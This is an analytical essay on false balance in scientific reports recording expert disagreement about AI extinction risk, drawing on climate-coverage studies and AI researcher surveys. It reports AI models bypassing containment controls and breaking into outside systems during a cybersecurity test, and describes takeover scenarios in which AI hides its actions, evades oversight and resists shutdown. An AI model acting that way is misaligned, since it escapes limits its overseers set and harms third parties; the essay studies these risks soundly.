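# False balance in scientific reports that record expert disagreement about AI extinction risk

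## The disagreement about AI extinction risk and the reports that record it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Two series of official scientific reports, one that grew out of a summit in Britain and one from the United Nations, record this disagreement for governments. The reports have to describe a split among experts without making any position look better supported than it is. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026.

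### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, a rival developer of the most capable AI systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

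Support also came from outside Anthropic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Coxon's complaint about the companies was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call the safety work fake.

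Others rejected the alarm within days. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the rhetoric deranged and denied that agents built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, could become superintelligent on their own. Some critics suspected the warning was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon answered that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, which removes one motive for him but not for colleagues who stayed.

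Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with the 6.1 million views of a very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024. He looked to timing to explain the difference, since the public had already turned against data centres when Coxon posted. He also pointed to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against extinction risk.

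People interpreted the new evidence in opposite ways. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models the same month. Coxon and Hubinger saw the break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) interviewed specialists who saw a faster version of an old problem. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits called the break-ins security incidents and would not predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was more worried, and expected that thousands of agents working together would eventually find a way past defences. The break-ins are good evidence that current systems can get past badly built controls, but people still disagree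 about whether much more capable systems could get past good ones.

### What people fear, and the numbers they give

In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) sorts doomsday scenarios into two kinds, misuse and loss of control. In a misuse scenario, people use AI to kill more effectively. A hostile state or a terrorist group might use a capable system to identify a lethal pathogen or disrupt the networks that supply food and energy.

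Loss of control can happen without a malicious person. In the usual account, a company uses AI to do AI research, and each generation of systems helps build a more capable one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Eventually people can no longer keep up with checking the results, and the system that emerges may have aims its makers did not intend. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what such a system would need to escape: long-term planning, skill at hiding its actions and evading oversight, access to real-world systems, and the ability to resist a shutdown. For extinction to follow, the system would also have to kill people, either in pursuit of its aims or as a side effect.

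Definitions of loss of control differ in strictness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets this beside the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A temporary failure to control a single model could meet the European definition. The extinction debate concerns the stricter sense, in which people cannot get control back. Loss of control in that sense is still distinct from extinction, because humanity could survive it, and misuse could kill everyone even if every AI system followed its instructions.

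Researchers often state their views as a p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The views Axios collected vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who now runs AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

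These numbers are hard to compare because people attach them to different events. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported Amodei's 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly". The time limits vary as well. Hubinger's 10%, which he gave as a minimum, covers ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, gives 10% to 20% over three decades, according to The Conversation. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, which nobody seriously expects, the total risk over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Hubinger's 10% then works out at about 1.05% a year, and Hinton's range at 0.35% to 0.74%. Two estimates of 10% can therefore differ by a factor of three in yearly risk. A p(doom) is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, and Hinton has told CNN that anyone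 who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### The high-risk position, the low-risk position and the views between them

The high-risk position is that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of control. A common argument for it is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and that systems that powerful would destroy humanity. A person can be unsure of both premises and still be worried. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance that AI becomes that powerful, and a 50% chance that it destroys humanity if it does, would put the overall risk at 25%.

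The low-risk position is that the chance of extinction is negligible or too speculative to guide policy, two claims that need separate support. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing. He disputes the premise of runaway improvement. He expects human bottlenecks inside AI companies to slow the process, and thinks models will stay uneven, superhuman at mathematics and software engineering but weak in intuition and creativity. Lambert admits that the insiders he disagrees with have forecast AI's capabilities better than he has. That record is a good reason to listen to them about what AI will be able to do, but it is weaker support for a forecast of extinction, because nobody has a record of forecasting that.

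*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, argues that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around them impractical. A reader could accept this and still think extinction quite likely.

Many people hold a qualified version of one position, or combine it with concerns that seem to belong to the other. Lambert thinks AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating. Newport denies the existential risk, but he expects serious harm from agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision, and he wants the companies to stop developing them. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent AI risks while learning to understand the existential one. Christiano's warning is conditional. He expects permanent loss of control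 if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment. An account that sorts the participants into two camps leaves out most of their differences over how likely extinction is, how it would come about, and whether a probability that nobody can measure should count in policy at all.

### What a scientific assessment is for

Few ministers and legislators can judge the technical claims about AI extinction risk themselves, but they have to make decisions while experts still disagree. For such cases governments commission scientific assessments, such as the well-known reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Appointed experts weigh the published studies against each other and set down what is known and what remains in dispute, without doing new research. By convention they leave the choice of policy to governments.

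Governments have particular reasons to want this help with AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, while government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Most countries lack the staff to assess the most capable models. Governments also face a problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

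Bengio and colleagues also explain that governments started their series because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". To do that, a government has to know how much evidence supports each position, not only that experts disagree.

### The two series of AI reports

The International AI Safety Report began with the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on 17 May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the report. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

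More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback, but the writing team had full discretion over the text. Industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The senior advisers held very different views. They included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that people should regard AI as a normal technology. The edition's evidence stops at December 2025, so it does not cover the July break-ins.

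The United Nations took up the subject later, when its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in one annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. Over 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity and cover only non-military AI. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

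In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published the Preliminary Report on 1 July, and the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027.

The Panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", so a report that played down dissent would fall short of it. The interim Safety Report took a similar approach, and the UK government presented the report's attention to areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent" as a form of transparency.

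The two series are less independent than their separate origins suggest. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, also sit on the UN Panel. If the two series describe the disagreement in the same way, that does not amount to two separate confirmations.

### The worry about recording a split

A report can truthfully state that experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. But if it gives no further detail, readers cannot tell whether the field divides evenly or a few dissenters face a large majority, or which position rests on experiments and which on argument alone. The position with weaker evidence, whether high-risk or low-risk, gains a claim on the attention of readers and governments because it appears in an official document beside better-supported views. If the low-risk position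 has the weaker evidence, a government that would rather wait can cite the disagreement as its reason.

The worry is that a report that records expert disagreement may give either extreme more credibility than its evidence supports, and that governments may then treat the disagreement as an official finding. Disclaimers may not prevent this. The Preliminary Report carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the United Nations, but at its launch Secretary-General António Guterres announced that "the science is here" and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026).

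## What false balance is and how it was found in climate reporting

Two decades before the AI reports existed, journalism scholars studied the same problem in newspaper coverage of climate change. American reporters had long followed a norm of balance, which meant quoting legitimate spokespeople for the conflicting sides of any significant dispute and giving each roughly equal attention. The norm works fairly well for an argument about taxes, but on a scientific question it can make a few dissenters look like half the field.

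### The 2004 study of American newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often this had happened. They searched four leading papers (the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times) for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, leaving out editorials, opinion columns and letters. They found 3,543 stories and coded a sample of 636 for how each one presented the cause of the warming and what governments should do about it.

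Of the 340 stories relevant to the cause of warming, 52.65% (179 stories) gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35.29% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6.18% stressed doubts about that contribution, and 5.88% presented only the case that people were warming the planet. Boykoff and Boykoff thought the stories that reported both views but emphasised the human contribution came closest to what scientists believed. They objected to how much weight sceptics got, but did not ask newspapers to stop mentioning them.

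"Balance as Bias" examined informational bias, meaning the distance between newspaper coverage and what scientists generally agreed on, rather than political bias. It relied mainly on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for the scientists' view. Ordinary working habits are enough to produce this kind of bias. A reporter with no time or training to check a claim can quote somebody who denies it, and the story looks fair. In 1992, for example, a Los Angeles Times story reported that some scientists believed carbon dioxide was dangerously heating the planet, and then that sceptics saw no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. Both statements accurately reported what people thought, but together they implied that scientists were evenly divided when they were not.

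In 1988 and 1989, the coverage of the causes of climate change did not differ significantly from the scientific view, but it did in every year from 1990 to 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff attributed the change to the politics of the issue and to a small group of sceptical spokespeople who became regular sources for reporters.

Their other measure is weaker. Of 367 stories about what to do, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too, reasoning that scientists generally agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepted the finding about causes but objected that the paper conflated scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection seems right, because evidence can show that emissions cause harm, but a choice between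 a carbon tax and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and values. A newspaper can therefore treat both as open options without misreporting the science. The low-risk position on AI mixes the same two kinds of claim, since whether a risk is too speculative to guide policy depends partly on how governments should act, which evidence alone cannot settle.

Boykoff and Boykoff also judged fifteen years of stories by one standard, although the IPCC grew more confident over that time. The phrase they quote about a "discernible" human influence on climate comes from a 1996 report. An evenly balanced story was therefore less of a fault in 1990 than in 2002, but they coded both the same way.

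### Later counts found less of it

Scholars kept citing the ageing 2004 figures as evidence of a current problem. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, counted 808 citations since 2016. The team, which included Maxwell Boykoff, set out to replace the old figures by coding 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. After they removed articles that took no view on the causes of climate change, 2,662 were left.

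Of these articles, 2,397 (90%) presented human activity as a significant cause of climate change alongside natural variation, which the team counted as accurate. Only 150 (5.6%) gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 113 (4.2%) denied the human contribution or treated it as negligible. Two articles attributed climate change to humans alone, which the team also counted as inaccurate.

Accuracy rose unevenly over the period, from about 87% to 92% on the team's trend line. It was lowest in 2010, at 81.82%, just after the Copenhagen climate summit and the theft of climate scientists' emails at the University of East Anglia. It was highest in 2015, at 96.28%. Accuracy varied more between newspapers than between years. In Canada, 97.4% of the Toronto Star's relevant articles were accurate, compared with 70.8% of the National Post's.

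The difference between 52.65% and 5.6% does not measure how much coverage improved, because the later study covers different newspapers, includes letters and editorials, and words its categories differently. Both studies include the New York Times and the Washington Post, and in the later one only 6.9% and 3.9% of their relevant articles, respectively, gave the two causes equal weight. Different coding could explain some of the fall but probably not most of it, especially since an earlier study by Boykoff had already found American coverage moving towards the scientific view in 2005 and 2006.

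McAllister and colleagues cite a study by Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser, who found that journalists still quoted contrarians but increasingly did so to dismiss them. They also cite Rachel Wetts, who found that press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as releases supporting it. McAllister told the podcast Planet Critical that newspapers now get the science right but give opponents of action too much room when covering solutions. Inkstain's objection applies here too, because coverage can be falsely balanced on whether a policy would cut emissions, which is a factual question, but not on whether the cut is worth the money.

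### The BBC's attempts at a rule

The BBC had to turn the criticism into instructions for its staff. In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the broadcaster, published a review of its science coverage by Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London. According to Chemistry World, Jones found it generally accurate and of high quality, but he thought an "over-rigid" application of the impartiality rules sometimes gave undue attention to marginal opinion, for example on genetically modified crops and the safety of the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella).

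His remedy was "due weight", which Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of 'due weight' in the BBC's coverage* (2012) explained as telling audiences where the weight of scientific opinion lay while keeping room for scientific disagreement. The Trust cited an early success from Newsnight, a current affairs programme. Its science editor had suggested that an item on primate research feature a discussion between two scientific perspectives instead of the usual "pro" and "anti" guests.

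The same review also contained evidence of the opposite weakness. A team from Imperial College London analysed the coverage and found that only one in eight broadcast news items about research included comment from a scientist unconnected with the work. Most news coverage of the review ignored this finding and focused on false balance, as a researcher who worked on the analysis complained in openDemocracy's *In search of nuance*. The BBC was giving fringe guests too much attention on a few controversial subjects and leaving many ordinary findings unchallenged. Telling it to include less dissent would have made the second problem worse.

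The rule was hard to apply on air. In February 2014 the radio programme Today put Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who denied climate change, opposite the climate scientist Sir Brian Hoskins. Jones complained that the BBC had not learned its lesson (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). A BBC executive, Ceri Thomas, replied that the producers had wanted Lawson to discuss policy and Hoskins the science, but the live debate had not gone as planned. Lawson returned to the programme in August 2017 and made false claims about climate change. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, later ruled that the BBC had not challenged him enough.

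In September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists a four-page guide, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The BBC told them they did "not need a 'denier' to balance the debate" about whether climate change was happening. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do. Journalists in effect had to decide how settled each question was, rather than ban or admit a guest on every subject. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist who reviewed the guide, welcomed it but wanted it to be more explicit about what counts as false balance.

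The BBC has since revised its general editorial guidelines. In the version in force from September 2025, the chapter on impartiality comes before the one on accuracy, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. This order does not show that the BBC's practice has changed, but critics of false balance would have preferred accuracy to come first.

### A definition in four parts

*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) gives the kind of definition that Hawkins was asking for. It defines false balance as portraying a disagreement as if the parties and their positions had equal or comparable standing when they do not. This definition is enough for a television debate between a climatologist and a denier, but it is less help with a report that makes a nine-to-one split look like two to one. In the wider sense, false balance means presenting positions as closer in support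 than the evidence for them warrants. Testing a report for it requires looking at four things.

- **Positions** are rival answers to a single question. If one expert is asked about extinction and another about job losses, there is no split between them to misreport.
- **Displayed weight** is the share of support that a report leads readers to attribute to each position. Explicit numbers affect it, and so do the order, the wording and the amount of attention. In both newspaper studies people had to judge it, since equal attention need not mean equal space.
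- **Warranted weight** is the share of support that the evidence justifies.
- **The gap** is the difference between displayed and warranted weight. False balance requires a gap in one direction, with the positions looking closer together than they are.

A simple measure of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between displayed and warranted weight, taken over all the positions. The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose the evidence warrants a 97 to 3 split and a broadcaster shows it as 50 to 50. The majority position loses 47 points and the minority position gains 47:

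gap = ½ × (|50 − 97| + |50 − 3|) = ½ × (47 + 47) = 47 points

Halving the sum avoids counting each point twice, as a loss for the majority and as a gain for the minority. The result runs from 0, when a report gives each position the weight it deserves, to 100, when it gives all the weight to a position that deserves none. The 97 matches a well-known figure for the percentage of relevant experts who agree that humans contribute to climate change. Terzian notes that a 2021 estimate puts it at 99.9%, which would raise the gap to 49.9 points.

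The measure also works for three or more positions. If the warranted weights are 60, 30 and 10, and a report shows 40, 30 and 30, the gap is ½ × (20 + 0 + 20) = 20 points. The gap does not show whether a report understates or exaggerates agreement. A report that shows a 70 to 30 split as 95 to 5 has a gap of 25 points and exaggerates the agreement. Comparing the majority's warranted lead with its displayed lead shows the direction of the error. In the climate illustration, the warranted lead is 94 points and the displayed lead is zero.

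Often nobody knows exactly how much weight each position deserves. Suppose the evidence shows only that position A deserves between 55 and 85 points out of 100, with position B getting the rest. A report that gives each position 50 points understates A by 5 to 35 points, so it is falsely balanced even though nobody can compute the exact error.

If the range for A is 40 to 70, an even display is off by between 0 and 20 points, and B might even be the better-supported position. Nobody could fairly say whether this report shows false balance. The range still rules out some displays. A report that gave A 90 points would overstate A's support by at least 20 points and so exaggerate the agreement. One can therefore sometimes identify a misleading report without a settled majority, provided the range is narrow enough or the report goes far enough outside it.

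### How it differs from related faults

False consensus is the opposite error, in which a report leaves out or softens dissent and so makes experts seem to agree more than they do. An editor worried about false balance may make this error, because leaving out a minority view is the easiest way to avoid giving it too much weight.

Manufactured doubt is deliberate and usually begins before any journalist is involved. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a 1998 plan by opponents of climate action that was leaked to the press. Its drafters met in the Washington office of the American Petroleum Institute. They proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media work. One of their measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which is close to what Boykoff and Boykoff later counted.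 Such a campaign can cause false balance, but a reporter can also produce it with the views of honest, unpaid dissenters, so showing that a report is falsely balanced does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive.

A falsely balanced report can mislead without containing a false statement, unlike Lawson's 2017 interview, which was plainly inaccurate. Correcting individual sentences will not fix a falsely balanced report, because it misleads through the impression it gives of how much support each side has. The newspaper studies also separate false balance from articles that put the weaker position ahead, such as the 113 articles in the 2021 count that denied or minimised the human role in climate change.

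### Evidence or numbers of experts

The definition leaves open how to work out the warranted weight. Terzian counts the philosopher Mikkel Gerken among the few in the discipline looking for remedies to false balance. Gerken approaches the question through a conflict between two ideals of science journalism. Under balanced reporting, journalists present opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them. Under reliable reporting, they present the hypotheses with the most reliable basis and leave out those without one. The ideals conflict when a dissenting view has weak support, because journalists would present it on equal terms under balanced reporting but omit it under reliable reporting.

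Gerken thinks critics who would give up balance altogether go too far. A rule against reporting any hypothesis that lacks a reliable basis would exclude new ideas that nobody has tested yet, rival explanations that researchers check to strengthen the accepted one, and questions raised by minorities who lack the means to investigate them. On his account, balanced reporting misleads people because it demands that journalists favour nobody. He would drop that demand but keep the range of views, and he thinks journalists should, whenever feasible, report opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the nature and strength of the scientific justification for each.

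This is possible because scientific justification comes in degrees and scientists can usually explain what justifies their claims. One of Gerken's examples is a news story that mentioned the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, then reported that the original study had rested on 12 children whose details its author had altered or misrepresented. The story also cited 17 earlier studies from seven countries, covering hundreds of thousands of children, so readers could see how little evidence supported the dissenting claim. Gerken's rule does not oblige journalists to mention every dissenter. A journalist writing about plate tectonics can leave out the idea that the Earth is flat, but one who mentions it must make clear that no good evidence supports it.

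The rule puts Gerken at odds with a common practice. Communication researchers recommend "weight-of-evidence" reporting to correct false balance, and in many versions this means telling readers how the experts divide. Two of them, Sharon Dunwoody and Patrice Kohl, proposed renaming it "weight of experts" for that reason. Counting experts is defensible because journalists and ministers can seldom judge the studies themselves, a count is easy to understand, and when nearly all specialists agree they usually have good evidence. Gerken accepts that consensus figures can be useful, but he wants journalists to explain the reasons behind the agreement, partly because some readers may take a bare figure as a sign of partisanship.

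A count of experts is also unreliable because it depends on who qualifies as an expert, and because a hundred specialists who have all read the same three papers do not supply a hundred independent judgements. These problems made little difference for climate change, because the experts' views matched the studies, and Boykoff and Boykoff could use the IPCC's reports as their standard without choosing between the two. On other questions, expert opinion and the evidence can differ. For example, 80 of 100 researchers might hold one view on a question nobody can test because they find an argument persuasive, and the evidence may not justify the confidence that the count suggests.

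It seems best to base warranted weight on the evidence and to treat the number of experts who hold a view as an indirect sign of that evidence. The number is a strong sign when the experts have tested their views and a weaker one when they are guessing. When the evidence is thin, the warranted weight should be given as a wide range.

### Five experts on existential risk

A small example shows how the definition applies to AI. In October 2025 The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, asked five experts one question and published their answers as *Does AI pose an existential risk* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). The introduction mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate, stated that there was no consensus on whether or how AI might cause extinction, and then reported that "Three out of five said no." Two days later the Australian site Startup Daily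 republished the piece under a headline that began *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) and added that 60% had said no.

The positions are already unclear. The question doesn't specify a probability or a time period, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably answer yes or no. A "no" could mean that the risk is negligible or that it is too speculative to worry about, and both count as the same vote.

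The displayed weight is easier to state, because a reader who goes by the tally will think the split is 60 to 40. The percentage in the republished headline makes this split look more like a survey result, although the headline also includes the number five.

The test fails because the warranted weight is unknown. Snoswell and colleagues all worked at Australian institutions, in fields from digital ethics to computational intelligence, and the introduction contains no explanation of how the editors chose them. Even a random sample of five would reveal very little about the balance of expert opinion, because the article's result, three to two in favour of "no", is almost equally likely under very different balances. It would occur about 20% of the time if 80% of all AI experts would answer no, and about 23% of the time if only 40% would.

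These two possibilities lead to opposite verdicts, even if the number of experts is a good guide to the evidence. If the field divides 80 to 20, a tally of 60 to 40 is off by 20 points and makes the positions look too close, which is false balance. If the field divides 40 to 60, the tally is also off by 20 points, but it puts the minority position ahead. If the field divides 60 to 40, the tally is exactly right.

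This evidence is not enough to show that the article is falsely balanced. But even without knowing how much weight each view warrants, a reader can identify one fault: the article reports a count of five experts without saying how little so small a count can show. The experts' detailed answers are more useful than the three-to-two tally, because they give reasons that a reader can weigh. Judging the tally would take a much larger sample of the field and a question that names both the event and the period.

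## Where AI experts stand on extinction risk

Since 2023 several teams have surveyed samples of AI researchers much larger than five, some in the thousands, but they asked different questions. Some teams asked which policies researchers favour, and others asked what worries them most or how probable they think extinction is. A researcher can be in the majority on one of these questions and in a small minority on another.

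### Slowing down

The newest result is about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers who answered a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The figure alone does not show whether most of the field agrees, because that depends on whom the surveyors invited, how many replied and what "slowing" meant in the question.

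Even if a firm majority of researchers favored slowing down AI development, that would not mean that most of them consider the extinction risk high. A researcher might want a slower pace because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and still think extinction is far-fetched. Another might put the risk at 20% but oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful country or company would take the lead.

Two years earlier, in June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) had asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone happy with the current pace would also disagree, so the two surveys do not show that opinion has moved towards slowing down.

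The evidence from employees of frontier AI companies is a petition rather than a survey. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, has 1,386 of their signatures. The signers see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development, which would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The number of signatures is good evidence that worry about control is common among people who build these systems. But the petition cannot show what share of employees agree, because nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign.

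### The greatest worry

The UCL survey is best known for a result that seems to favour the low-risk position. O'Donovan and colleagues invited a random sample of 99,516 people whose AI papers appeared in an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 of the responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

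One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team labelled the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. Only 3.4% of the answers, about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues called this a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks, and concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. A member of the team went further in an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), which continues "Our survey suggests not".

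The 3.4% figure is a poor guide to how many researchers take existential risk seriously, because respondents had to name a single concern. Somebody who thinks extinction is 10% likely and disinformation certain might well write down disinformation. In the same survey, 77% of researchers ticked misinformation and fake news when they could choose as many harms as they liked from a list, but only 8.8% named misinformation when they had to name one thing. There is no comparable pair of figures for existential risk, because it wasn't among the harms that Tech Brew listed as researchers' top concerns.

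No worry came close to a majority anyway. The most common, malicious use, appeared in 10.6% of answers, and job losses in 7.1%.

The team's labels also separate answers that belong together in the extinction debate. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were coded separately from existential risk, although the sample answer for "disempowerment" was a worry about humans eventually being disempowered. Adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, still a small minority, and less if some answers carried more than one label. The survey is good evidence that extinction was not what most AI researchers thought of first in 2024, and a reader who knew only the news coverage would probably have guessed otherwise.

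Researchers' worries varied with what they expected AI to become. Just over half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of the others. Part of the disagreement about extinction therefore seems to be about how capable AI will become, and there is much more evidence on that now than in mid-2024.

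O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped people by their views of both risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits. Only 9.5% were sceptics, compared with 25.3% of the public. Many AI researchers are both optimistic and worried, which counting optimists against pessimists would hide.

### Whether the unworried have met the arguments

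Severin Field tried to explain the disagreement with a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, whose answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that users can control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that might become uncontrollable. Respondents disagreed less about what researchers should do, with 78% agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

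Field also tested whether respondents knew the ideas behind the high-risk position. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown, because those aims help with almost any goal. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these ideas.

Reading more might make the unworried researchers worry, but the correlation is just as compatible with people who already find the danger plausible going on to read about it. Not knowing a view's technical terms doesn't make someone wrong to reject it, and most people who reject astrology can't define its terms. A researcher may also know the idea without knowing the name. Separating these explanations would take an experiment in which some unfamiliar researchers read the arguments and others do not.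 The sample is also small, so even if Field had drawn it at random, the 78% and the 21% would each be uncertain by about eight points either way.

Field and two co-authors later interviewed 25 AI researchers at length about AI systems that do AI research. Field reported in his newsletter, The Attack Surface, that 20 of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, because capabilities could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee them. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The interviewers chose whom to approach, so the result does not show that 80% of the field agrees. The 20 also do not necessarily expect extinction, since someone can consider a risk urgent because it is still avoidable.

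### Asking people who already care

AI safety specialists give much higher estimates in surveys. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled their invitees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 25%.

These people have probably thought about the question longer than almost anyone, which is a reason to listen to them. But people seldom spend a career on a danger they consider negligible, so inviting them to a summit about existential security almost guarantees a high median risk estimate. The result describes one community well, but it doesn't show that better-informed experts are correcting less-informed ones, because the same selection would occur whether or not the danger was real.

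An audience without special expertise can be just as self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard University, where the median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60% and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 5%. They thought the self-selected audience explained part of the difference, though they had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the polls.

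### The 2023 survey

The figure most people quote comes from an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Of the respondents, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

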